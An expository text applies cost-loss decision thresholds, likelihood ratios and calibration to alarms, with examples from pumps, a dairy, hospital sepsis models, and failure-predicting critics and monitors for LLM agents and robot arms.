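Operators often know something that the alarm does not measure. Suppose the pump's operator noticed a grinding noise earlier in the shift. Experience suggests that this noise occurs before 60% of failures and in 20% of normal shifts, so its likelihood ratio is 3. If the noise and the warning are independent given the pump's state, the operator can multiply their ratios, as Szolovits recommends for separate detectors. The combined ratio is 18 × 3 = 54, which gives posterior odds of 54 to 499 and a 9.8% probability of failure. The operator should stop the pump, although neither the warning nor the noise alone would justify it.

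The absence of grinding is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. An operator who hears the warning but no grinding should put the probability of failure at 1.8%. After the warning alone, any further evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 1.5 would raise the pump's probability of failure past the threshold for acting.

Independence given the true state means that, among failing pumps, the noise is equally common whether or not the alarm has sounded, and that the same holds among normal pumps. This condition fails if the noise and the alarm have a common cause, such as a loose mounting that could make a healthy pump grind and also shake the sensor enough to set off the alarm. The operator should then consider how common the noise is in shifts when the alarm has sounded. Suppose it occurs in 65% of those shifts when the failure is real and in 50% when it is not. Its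 ratio is then only 1.3, the combined ratio is 23.4, and the probability of failure is 4.5%, so the operator should let the pump run. Multiplying 18 by 3, as if the two signals were independent, would have led to the wrong decision. If the noise accompanies every warning, true or false, it adds no information.

Cazares applies the same idea to cargo. The first scanner flags 590 items, of which 90 contain a threat, so its PPV is 15%. A slower and more expensive scanner then examines only those 590. It flags 88 of the 90 threats and 20 of the 500 harmless items, so 81% of its alarms are true, but it misses two threats that the first scanner caught. Its PPV is high partly because the first scan raised the base rate from 1% to 15%. The calculation is valid even if the two scanners are not independent, because the second scanner's error rates in this example apply to items that the first has already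 flagged. If a buyer instead used error rates from a test on ordinary cargo, the result could be too optimistic, because a dense but harmless object that sets off one scanner may also set off the other.

Combining evidence is much harder if each source reports a probability instead of a likelihood ratio. Szolovits imagines a doctor whose radiologist reports an 80% chance of lung cancer and a 20% chance of valley fever, a fungal infection, while the laboratory reports a 60% chance of lung cancer and a 40% chance of tuberculosis. Each figure already includes a guess at the base rates, and the doctor, who knows where the patient has been travelling, cannot remove those guesses.

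### When the alert is far better than the operator

In the Israeli dairy, an alert means that a milk container is empty. Douer and colleagues estimate that each container produces 4.8 true alerts a day and about 0.0012 false ones, so the odds that an alert is true are about 3,900 to 1.

The second piece of evidence is the operator's impression, which is correct about 90% of the time. The operator is nine times as likely to think the container still holds milk when it does as when it is empty, so that impression cuts the odds that it is empty from 3,900:1 to about 430:1.

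Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels and inspecting an empty one costs 750, so flushing is the better choice whenever the odds that the container is empty are above 5,040/750, or 6.7 to 1. Inspecting after an alert would be the better choice only if the operator's doubt cut the odds by a factor of about 580, which would require an operator who was right about 99.8% of the time. The doubt of an operator who is right 90% of the time cuts the odds by a factor of only 9, so complying with every alert is optimal.

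Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the sensor and the operator's memory do not tend to fail together. This is reasonable, since the sensor fails because of an electrical short. The 90% is more doubtful, because it is the operators' own estimate and averages vague impressions with definite memories. Someone who clearly remembers filling a container half an hour ago has much stronger evidence than 9 to 1 that it is not empty, because the milk normally lasts four hours. If such a memory is wrong less than once in several hundred times, the operator should go and look.

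Douer and colleagues used the case to test a measure of human responsibility, the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model. It divides the uncertainty about the operator's action once the alert system's output is known by the uncertainty beforehand. The result is 1 if the operator's actions are independent of the alerts and 0 if the alerts completely determine them. An operator who always complies, which is the best policy given the costs, scores 0.

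The dairy's staff disagreed about a case the researchers described, in which the shift supervisor had filled a container half an hour earlier and then left the control room. When a false alert came, the operator flushed the container at once, and the dairy lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator who rated the case considered the action mostly correct, while the shift supervisor who rated it held the operator in the case fully responsible. Only five employees answered, so their ratings are anecdotal.

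The supervisor argued that the operator should have called to ask. The supervisor had better evidence, but the operator could not have known which alert to ask about. Calling about every alert would take roughly 3,900 calls for each false alert caught. Even if the supervisor always knew the answer, a call would be worth making only if it cost less than about 1.30 shekels.

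## What poor calibration does to the decision

The pump's alarm has only two outputs, so the operator has to work out the probability of failure from its error rates. Many newer systems display a probability. If the pump's control panel showed a 10% risk of failure, the operator could compare that figure directly with the 5% threshold, provided the figure was right. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The panel is well calibrated at 10% if the pump is about to fail in roughly one in ten of the shifts when the panel shows 10%.

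### Misstated probabilities and weak warnings

People use "poorly calibrated" for two different faults. One is a misstated probability, as when the panel shows 10% in shifts where the pump fails only 3% of the time. The other is an alarm that sounds so readily that its PPV stays below the threshold, like the pump's alarm, whose PPV is 3.5%. If that alarm displayed "3.5%" whenever it sounded and "0.02%" whenever it was silent, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would still have no reason to stop the pump.

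The alarm lacks discrimination, the ability to separate failing pumps from normal ones. A panel that showed the base rate of 0.2% in every shift would also be perfectly calibrated, but useless. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, make the same point about any predictor that gives every case the same probability. A panel that showed 90% before every failure and 80% in every normal shift would discriminate perfectly, but an operator who believed it would stop the pump every shift. The plant could repair this panel by relabelling 90% as 100% and 80% as 0%, but relabelling would not help with the panel that always shows 0.2%.

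Neither fault changes the threshold, which depends only on the costs. Distrust of the panel is a reason to adjust the probability. Weak or unreliable evidence justifies a smaller rise from the base rate, which makes the threshold harder to reach. An operator who lowered the probability and also raised the threshold for stopping the pump, say to 20%, would be counting the same doubt twice. If the panel is known to understate the risk, the probability should be adjusted upward, so a reading of 3% is a reason to stop when the true risk is 10%.

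### What a wrong probability costs

Let q be the true frequency of failure in the shifts when the panel shows a given figure. Stopping the pump costs 10 units, and running it has an expected cost of 200q.

Suppose the panel shows more than 5% but q is below 5%. The operator stops the pump when running it would have been cheaper, and loses 10 − 200q. Since 10 is 200 × 0.05, this equals 200 × (0.05 − q). If the panel shows less than 5% but q is above 5%, the operator lets the pump run and loses 200q − 10, or 200 × (q − 0.05). If both figures are on the same side of 5%, the operator does what the correct figure would have recommended and loses nothing. The expected loss from a wrong probability is therefore:

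loss = L × |q − p*| if the stated probability and q are on opposite sides of p*, and 0 otherwise

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. When the four outcomes have four different costs, H + B replaces L.

| Panel shows | True frequency | Operator's choice | Better choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | Stop | Run | 4 |
| 3% | 10% | Run | Stop | 10 |
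| 40% | 10% | Stop | Stop | 0 |
| 5.1% | 4.9% | Stop | Run | 0.2 |
| 4% | 60% | Run | Stop | 110 |

The error of 30 percentage points in the third row costs nothing, while the 7-point errors in the first two rows cost 4 or 10 units. Overstating the risk costs at most 10 units, the cost of a needless stop, but understating it can cost up to 190.

For an operator with one fixed threshold, calibration matters only at that threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves this for scores that rise with the true risk. Such a score leads to the best decisions that any relabelling of it could produce if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold. A supplier whose customers have different thresholds needs good calibration across the whole range. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* finds that errors matter most for risks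 close to the threshold. This is consistent with the formula, because a small error can put such a case on the wrong side of the threshold, although each such mistake does little harm.

### When a system is worse than none

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, studied these losses in simulated patients. They measured net benefit, which adds 1 for each sick patient treated, subtracts the threshold odds for each healthy patient treated, and divides the total by the number of patients. For the pump, each prevented failure would add 1 and each needless stop would subtract 1/19. Van Calster and Vickers called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one.

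One study took correct probabilities for 500,000 patients and distorted them in four ways, making them too high, too low, too extreme or too close to the average. The distortions did not change the order of the patients, so discrimination stayed the same, but all four reduced net benefit. Probabilities that were too high made the model harmful at some thresholds above the base rate of disease, and those that were too low made it harmful at some thresholds below it. Probabilities that were too extreme made it harmful at some thresholds on both sides of the base rate. Probabilities that were too close to the average never made it harmful.

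The pattern depends on what people would do without the model. If the threshold is above the base rate, the best policy without a model is to treat no one, so a model can make things worse only by overstating the risk and causing needless treatment. The pump is such a case, with a threshold of 5% and a base rate of 0.2%. If the panel understates the risk, the operator can miss a chance to save 190 units, but the plant is no worse off than with no panel, because the operator would have let the pump run anyway. The plant can end up worse off only if the panel overstates the risk.

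Van Calster and Vickers give one example from practice, a version of the Framingham score, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Among general-practice patients in the United Kingdom, 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed the disease. The score overestimated their risk, and doctors who used it with a threshold of about 20% or more would have done better to treat no one.

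Miscalibration did less damage when discrimination was good or the threshold was close to the base rate. The pump's threshold is 25 times its base rate, so its operator cannot rely on the second condition. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, report a proof that decisions based on a calibrated model are not harmful in this sense.

### Acting on a doubtful probability

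Operators often do not know how well a system is calibrated. Suppose the panel shows 20%, but the plant has changed the pump's seals since the supplier tested the system. The operator thinks the true probability of failure is equally likely to be 20% or 4%. Running the pump has an expected cost of 40 units at 20% and 8 units at 4%, an average of 24. A 12% probability of failure gives the same expected cost, so the operator should treat the reading as 12% and stop the pump.

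The general rule is to average the possible true frequencies, weighting each by its probability, and compare the result with the threshold. In this example the operator should stop the pump unless at least 94% sure that the reading means 4%, because 0.94 × 4% + 0.06 × 20% is about 5%, the threshold. When the reading is closer to the threshold, less doubt is enough to change the decision. If the panel shows 8% and the operator thinks this is equally likely to mean 8% or 1%, the average is 4.5%, and the pump should run.

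The weights should depend on the reading, because a system that exaggerates will show high figures more often than a sound one. Suppose a sound panel would show 20% in one shift in 1,000 and a faulty one in one shift in 100. An operator who began the shift thinking the two equally likely should, on seeing 20%, think the panel ten times as likely to be faulty as sound. The weighted average is then (20% + 10 × 4%)/11, or about 5.5%, which is barely enough to justify a stop.

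The operator can also calculate the value of finding out whether 20% or 4% is the right probability. If the two are equally likely, stopping the pump costs 10 units. An operator who knew which was right would stop the pump at 20%, which costs 10 units, and leave it running at 4%, which has an expected cost of 8, for an average of 9. Knowing the answer saves only one unit on this reading, but it would be useful again each time the panel showed 20%. Some operators already have a sense of how often a warning is right, but they may need to discount that in the same way.

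### Measuring calibration

The usual way to check calibration is to sort past predictions into groups with similar stated probabilities and compare those probabilities with how often failures occurred. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each group against the stated probability. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, and points below it show that the system overstated the risk. The expected calibration error summarises the diagram as the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each group weighted by its number of cases.

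That average can hide a serious error near the threshold. Suppose the plant has records of 100,000 shifts, in 200 of which the pump failed:

| Panel shows | Shifts | Failures | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | 99,000 | 170 | 0.17% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The gap is zero in 99% of shifts and 7 percentage points in the other 1%, so the expected calibration error is 0.0007, which looks almost perfect. But an operator who trusted the panel would stop the pump 1,000 times at a cost of 10,000 units, and the 170 failures in the other shifts would cost 34,000. The total of 44,000 units is 10% more than the 40,000 the plant would lose by ignoring the panel.

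A low calibration error does limit the average loss. Under Motro and colleagues' bound on the loss from a misjudged probability, the average is at most 200 times the error, or 0.14 units per shift here. That is about a third of the 0.4 units per shift that the operator would lose to failures without any warning system. When failures are rare, nearly every case is easy to predict, so the calibration error will be low even if the few high readings are badly wrong.

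A model that predicts psychiatric emergencies among outpatients shows why calibration needs checking across the whole range of probabilities. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* reports that observed rates followed the stated probabilities between 0 and 3%, but that the model was less accurate at higher probabilities. The clinic chose a cost-benefit ratio of 0.09, which implies a threshold of 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. That is above the range where the probabilities were most accurate.

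Measures that barely change when the predictions change slightly can also mislead. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make it 50% every day, which is perfectly calibrated, so the forecaster gets an excellent score on a measure based on that distance. Yet someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% will make the wrong choice every day. The expected calibration error is 50.01%, which does reveal the fault.

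Researchers have therefore tried to measure calibration by its effect on decisions. Zhao and colleagues call a predictor decision-calibrated for a set of users if the average loss each user would calculate from its predictions equals the average loss that user suffers. For the pump, the average predicted probability of failure in the shifts when the operator stops it should match the frequency of failure in those shifts, and likewise for the shifts when the pump runs. Users then know what average loss to expect from their decisions, and none of them could reduce it by following the decision rule of another user in the set.

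Researchers tested a correction method on a program that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven conditions. Before the correction, a hospital using the program's probabilities to choose between treatment and no treatment would usually have suffered a much larger loss than it expected. Afterwards, the actual and expected losses nearly matched. The main benefit of the correction was that users could predict their losses. In a wider test with 500 randomly generated sets of losses, it improved the decisions themselves only slightly.

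Later work quantifies how much a user could lose by trusting the predictions. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) describes Calibration Decision Loss, a measure that Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, as the largest gain that recalibrating the predictions could bring in any decision task. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) shows that approximate decision calibration is enough to limit this kind of loss. The limit grows in proportion to the calibration error and the number of available actions.

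Calibration Decision Loss has a practical flaw, which Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. If a system gives a slightly different probability every time, each probability in the record has only one outcome. Judged in hindsight, even a perfect forecaster then looks badly wrong, however long the record. They prove that no measure can avoid this problem and also protect users who respond to the exact probabilities. They propose that users round the probability first, so that an operator treats 9.8% and 10.3% alike, and they give a measure that puts an upper limit on the loss of anyone who responds in roughly this way.

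### Recalibration and its limits

A plant that has records of past readings and failures can correct the panel's figures. Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve that has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

log odds of failure = a + b × log odds shown

A negative a lowers all the probabilities, and a b below 1 pulls extreme ones towards 50%. Suppose b is 1 and the records show that a reading of 10% corresponds to a 3% chance of failure. The correction then multiplies all the odds by about 0.28, so a reading of 16% becomes 5%. Since the threshold probability is still 5%, the operator should stop the pump when the uncorrected panel shows more than 16%.

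Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher reading never means a lower risk. Suppose the pump failed in 2% of shifts with a reading of 5%, 7% of those with a reading of 10%, and 5% of those with a reading of 20%. The last two failure rates are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of shifts. If the two groups are the same size, both readings become 6%. Isotonic regression can correct more kinds of calibration error than Platt scaling, but it needs more data. With three shifts a day, the pump would take about 45 years to fail 100 times, so the plant would have to combine records from many pumps, and those pumps may not be alike.

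Neither method adds information about which pumps are failing. *Evidence of Absence* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) gives an example from a system that uses microphones on a car to detect vehicles hidden around a corner. Reading the system's raw score as a probability gave an expected calibration error of 0.167, which isotonic regression reduced to 0.034. At the middle of three alarm settings, the system detected 88% of hidden vehicles, on average 1.7 seconds before they came into view, but gave 107 false alarms per hour. The strictest setting still gave 58 per hour, and the loosest gave 262.

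These rates are imprecise because the test included only about six minutes of sound without a hazard. The rate of 107 per hour comes from about 11 false alarms, and its 95% interval runs from 19 to 214. Even 19 per hour would mean a false alarm about every three minutes. The corrected probabilities would help a driver judge each alarm, but they could not make the sounds of hidden vehicles easier to tell from background noise. They would also be of little use if the driver could not avoid the collision.

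Recalibration can also go out of date. A calibrated reading of 10% depends on the base rate in the records, which for the pump is one failure in 500 shifts. The evidence behind the reading raises the odds of failure from 1:499 to 1:9, a factor of about 55. The same evidence would mean a 36% chance of failure on a worn pump that fails once in 100 shifts, and 2.7% on a new one that fails once in 2,000. If only the base rate has changed, the operator can correct the reading by multiplying its odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old. If the likelihood ratio has changed too, as it may when pumps age, the operator needs new records to correct the reading.

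Van Calster and Vickers give a medical example. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation has no benefit if the tissue is benign. A model built from 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue, estimated the probability that a patient's tissue was benign. Among 315 patients in Indiana, only 27% had benign tissue, and the best-fitting b was 0.53, so the model's probabilities were much too extreme. The different base rate cannot fully explain this, because a change in base rate alone would alter a but leave b at 1. The model was harmful at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Recalibration removed the harm, though Van Calster and Vickers fitted the correction to the same Indiana patients on whom they tested it.

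In the microphone study, Xu and Sankar found that some parts of a system transfer better than others. They set the alarm cutoff and probability correction at four road junctions and tested them at a fifth. Detection was 86% with 97 false alarms per hour, almost the same as before. But the program that recognises vehicle sounds had been trained on recordings from all five junctions. When they retrained it without recordings from the fifth, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 per hour. In a moving car, whose own noise masks other vehicles, the middle setting detected only 29% of them.

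### A hospital sepsis alert at new sites

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat when doctors recognise it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured its discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's was only 0.63, much lower than its developer had reported.

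Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the old version's at every site. For each system, they found the score from 0 to 100 at which an alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

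| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% | False-alarm rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

With Emory's cutoff of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of Michigan's alerts were true because the model discriminated less well there, so base rates do not explain the differences in PPV. A PPV of 13% can justify a quick check by a nurse, for which the threshold may be low, but not a treatment whose threshold is 20%.

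Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. However high the cutoff, no more than half of the patients above it had sepsis. When the researchers treated the scores as probabilities, the calibration error was 0.05 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model. Only 2.9% of visits met that definition, so giving every patient a risk of zero would have produced a lower error, 0.029. They judged the calibration relatively poor and found that the model gave a net benefit only at low thresholds.

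The probability that an alert is correct also depends on the period it covers, as the most recent evaluation shows. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a copy of the model without local training on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, using a cutoff of 25. When they counted each stay once, by its highest relevant score, the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

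A doctor deciding whether to watch a patient closely for the rest of the stay needs a probability for the whole stay, while one deciding whether to give antibiotics now needs a probability for the next few hours. The pump's operator, who decides shift by shift, needs a probability for a single shift. With a base rate of 0.2% per shift, the chance of at least one failure in a month of 90 shifts is about 16%. A panel that gave the risk for the coming month could therefore be perfectly calibrated and show 16% when nothing was wrong. An operator who compared that figure with the 5% threshold for a single shift would stop a healthy pump every time.

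## When acting may not help

The pump's 5% threshold assumes that stopping the pump always prevents the failure and never causes one. In practice, stopping may not save a pump whose shaft has already cracked, and a stop and restart can damage a sound one. In a safety digest, the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes startups and shutdowns of process units as significantly more hazardous than normal operation.

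### A remedy that can fail or do harm

Three numbers describe an imperfect remedy:

- r is the probability that acting prevents a failure that would otherwise have happened
- d is the probability that acting causes a failure that would not otherwise have happened (in the earlier formula for four costs, d was a cost)
- k is the cost of acting

As before, L is the loss from a failure and p is the probability of failure if the operator does nothing. Not acting has an expected cost of pL. Acting costs k, plus L if a failure happens anyway. That can come about in two ways: the action fails to prevent a real failure, with probability p(1 − r), or it causes a new one, with probability (1 − p)d. Acting is therefore better when:

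k + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)dL < pL

Dividing by L and collecting the terms in p gives:

d + k/L < p(r + d)

p* = (d + k/L) / (r + d)

If the remedy is perfect, r is 1 and d is 0, so the threshold is still k/L. If stopping the pump instead prevents 70% of failures and causes a failure in 1% of the shifts when the pump was sound, the threshold is (0.01 + 0.05)/(0.7 + 0.01), or about 8.5%.

This changes what the operator should do. If the plant reduces its alarm's false-alarm rate to 2%, the probability of failure after a warning is 8.3%. That is well above 5% but just below 8.5%, so the operator should let the pump run. The decision is close, with an expected cost of 16.8 units for stopping and 16.5 for running. Stopping would be slightly better if it prevented 72% of failures instead of 70%.

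| Failures that stopping prevents (r) | Chance that stopping causes one (d) | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 100% | 1% | 5.9% |
| 70% | 0% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 1% | 8.5% |
| 70% | 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 1% | 29% |
| 5% | 1% | 100% |

In the last row, stopping is not worthwhile even if the pump is certain to fail, because a 5% chance of saving 200 units is worth 10 units, which is no more than a stop costs. If r is below k/L, no warning can justify acting.

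If stopping the pump can cause the same disaster it is meant to prevent, the threshold cannot fall below d/(r + d), which is 1.4% here, however large the loss. The base rate is only 0.2%, so a possible loss of a million units no longer justifies stopping every shift, although it did when the remedy was perfect. Stopping every shift would cause about seven disasters for each one it prevented.

The formula uses the same loss for a failure caused by the operator as for any other failure. If a bad stop caused only a minor fault, with a loss of 20 units, the threshold would be 7.3%.

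Doctors face the same problem with anticoagulants, which prevent many but not all blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. For patients who have already had a clot, Djulbegovic and colleagues consider treatment worthwhile if the risk of another is above a threshold. They calculate it by dividing the harm of treatment by the share of clots it prevents. If a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, and a bleed was as bad as a clot, the threshold would be 2.5%. Any treated patient can suffer this harm, whereas d applies only when no failure was coming.

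### Accurate predictions and harmful interventions

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether predicting failure helps to prevent it in AI agents. The agents were language models that carry out a task in several steps, such as searching for information and then answering a question. After each step, a second, smaller model, the critic, estimated the probability that the agent would fail. If the estimate was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

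The critic discriminated well, with an AUC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. But on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it did not improve the success rate of any of the three agents:

| Agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic, four versions | Success with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% | 65% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% | 75% |
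| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–38% | 68% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 26 percentage points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the agent immediately named the correct actor from a film, but after the critic intervened, it began searching and used up its steps without answering. The share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

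Vasudev and colleagues counted only successes and failures, with no separate cost of intervening. With k at zero, the threshold formula becomes their rule, which is to use the critic if p is above d/(r + d). In a trial on 50 simulated household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark, the critic rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and spoiled about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). The threshold was therefore 0.56/0.68, or about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time without help, so the rule predicted a benefit. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version of the critic raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

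The rule predicted the direction of the change better than its size. The trial's rates imply a gain of about 8 points on the full set, but the researchers found a gain of 2.8. The estimate of d is also rough because the 50-task trial had so few successes.

In this rule, p is the failure rate across all tasks. The rates r and d also cover all tasks, including any on which the critic never intervened. The rule therefore helps a developer decide whether to switch the critic on. To decide whether to act on a particular alarm, the developer would instead need the probability of failure given that alarm and the effects of intervening in similar cases.

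Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's response to interruption matters more than the critic's accuracy, but their results for a perfect critic, which would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, only partly support this. A perfect critic would have added only 4 to 8 points, so the remedy does limit the benefit. But a perfect critic would also have prevented all of MiniMax-M2.1's loss, so accuracy matters too. The two remedies were very simple, and a more precise correction might spoil fewer runs.

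A high failure rate does not justify intervening if the intervention cannot fix the failure. Vasudev and colleagues also tested programming tasks on which the model had a single attempt and a retry gave it no new information. Qwen-3-8B failed 90% of them. Undoing its answer lowered its success rate by 2 points and a warning left the rate unchanged, but the test was too small to show whether either intervention had an effect.

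### The difference that acting makes

A single value of r describes the average failure, but the same equipment can fail for different reasons. Suppose the pump's panel correctly shows a 20% risk in two shifts. In the first, the likely fault is a worn seal, and stopping prevents 95% of seal failures. In the second, the likely fault is a cracked shaft, and stopping prevents only 10% of shaft failures. If d is 1% in both cases, the threshold is about 6% for the seal and 55% for the shaft. The operator should stop the pump in the first shift and let it run in the second, even though the probability of failure is the same.

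Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, call the quantity that decides the matter the intervention advantage. It is the expected value of intervening minus the expected value of continuing, given the situation at that moment. For the pump:

advantage of stopping = prL − (1 − p)dL − k

At a 20% risk, the advantage of stopping the pump is 26.4 units for the seal fault and −7.6 for the shaft fault. An operator who knows only that the two faults are equally likely should stop the pump in both cases, for an average gain of 9.4 units. An operator who could tell them apart would stop only for the seal and gain 13.2 units on average. Recalibrating the panel cannot provide the extra 3.8 units, because the 20% it shows in both shifts is already correct.

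Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of loss on ALFWorld. They replayed each run to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for a handover and for each step. They calculated regret, the average difference in score between the best option and the one chosen.

When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. A prediction that high was a good reason not to let the agent continue, but it was little help in choosing between handing over and quitting.

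Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Zhang and colleagues chose new cutoffs from earlier results after each correction, which compensates for a distorted scale even without recalibration. Recalibration does help the pump's operator, who uses a fixed threshold.

The researchers then changed what the program learned to predict, while keeping its inputs, learning method and procedure for choosing cutoffs the same. Regret was 0.51 when the program was trained to predict failure and 0.09 when it was trained to predict the value of handing over. Part of the difference probably came from poor cutoffs, which the researchers chose using as few as four cases per run. With cutoffs chosen in hindsight, a similar failure score had a regret of 0.275, still well above 0.09.

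The expert in these tests was a planning program built into the simulation. In a more realistic test on 300 new tasks, the agent could hand over to a stronger language model, GPT-5.4:

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 24% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |
| Decide by predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Decide by predicted results of each option | 35% | 45% |

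The last policy was the best of the four, but after counting costs and failures, it scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every task after one step. Some of its advantage may therefore come from quitting at the right time.

The gain also depended on the remedy. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the remedy was to have the same model check its answer, predicting the results of each option reduced regret by 0.03 or less. If a remedy always works, the decision requires only the probability of failure. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −0.5, and a correction that always works subtracts 0.1. As in the simple cost-loss rule, the operator then corrects the answer whenever the probability of error is above 0.1/1.5, or 1 in 15.

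*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three causes of failure in programming agents, which suggests why accurate alarms may not identify the failures that a remedy can fix. If the problem is too hard, the system should stop or ask a person for help. If the model is too weak, a stronger one may succeed. A retry helps only if the model can solve the problem and this attempt failed by chance.

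In one study, a score based only on how often other models failed each problem predicted failure with an AUC of 0.92. Programs that read the attempt itself reached only about 0.62, and added nothing measurable once the difficulty of the problem and the identity of the model were known. An alarm from such a program mostly indicates a hard problem or a weak model, so a retry will probably fail too.

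Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Early in an attempt, monitors had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.55, which is at or barely above chance. Stopping unpromising attempts became a worthwhile way to save computing resources only at an AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

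### How many false alarms a robot can afford

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reasoning to simulated robot arms that follow written instructions to move objects. One of its monitors raised an alarm when the arm had gone too long without progress. The response was to stop, reset the scene and start again.

They calculated a break-even false-alarm rate, at which acting on every alarm costs as much as ignoring them all. These are the figures for one robot, with all costs measured in resets:

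| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.72% |
| Failures that set off the alarm | 87.9% |
| Average step at which the alarm sounds in those failures | 133 |
| Step at which a failed attempt times out | 220 |
| Cost of a typical successful attempt of 97 steps | 0.1 |
| Average cost of completing a task if nobody acts on alarms | 0.297 |

A failed attempt needs a reset whether or not the alarm sounds, so a true alarm saves only time. Stopping at step 133 instead of 220 saves 87 steps, worth 0.090 resets. The monitor detects 87.9% of failures, so the average saving is 0.079 resets per failure.

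A false alarm costs one reset, plus an average of 0.297 to complete the task from the beginning. It also saves the 54 steps that the interrupted attempt still needed, worth 0.056. The net cost is 1.241 resets. If f is the false-alarm rate, acting on alarms breaks even when:

0.1372 × 0.079 = 0.8628 × f × 1.241

This gives f = 1.01%. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms raised the average cost of completing a task by 0.0835 resets, or 28%.

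By these figures, about two thirds of the monitor's alarms were true. But the harm from a false alarm was nearly 14 times the benefit from a true one, so acting on an alarm would have been worthwhile only if it was at least 93% likely to be true. For the pump, by contrast, a warning can be worth acting on even if more than nine in ten are false. Even if the monitor had recognised every failing attempt at its first step, acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only with a false-alarm rate of no more than about 3%.

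The researchers chose how much weight to give time, but the result does not depend much on that choice. Acting on alarms was still worse than ignoring them when they valued the time of a typical successful attempt at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. The type of failure matters more. Every failure in the simulation was a timeout, which damages nothing. If each failure also did damage equivalent to more than about 0.6 resets, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, acting would be worthwhile even at the observed false-alarm rate.

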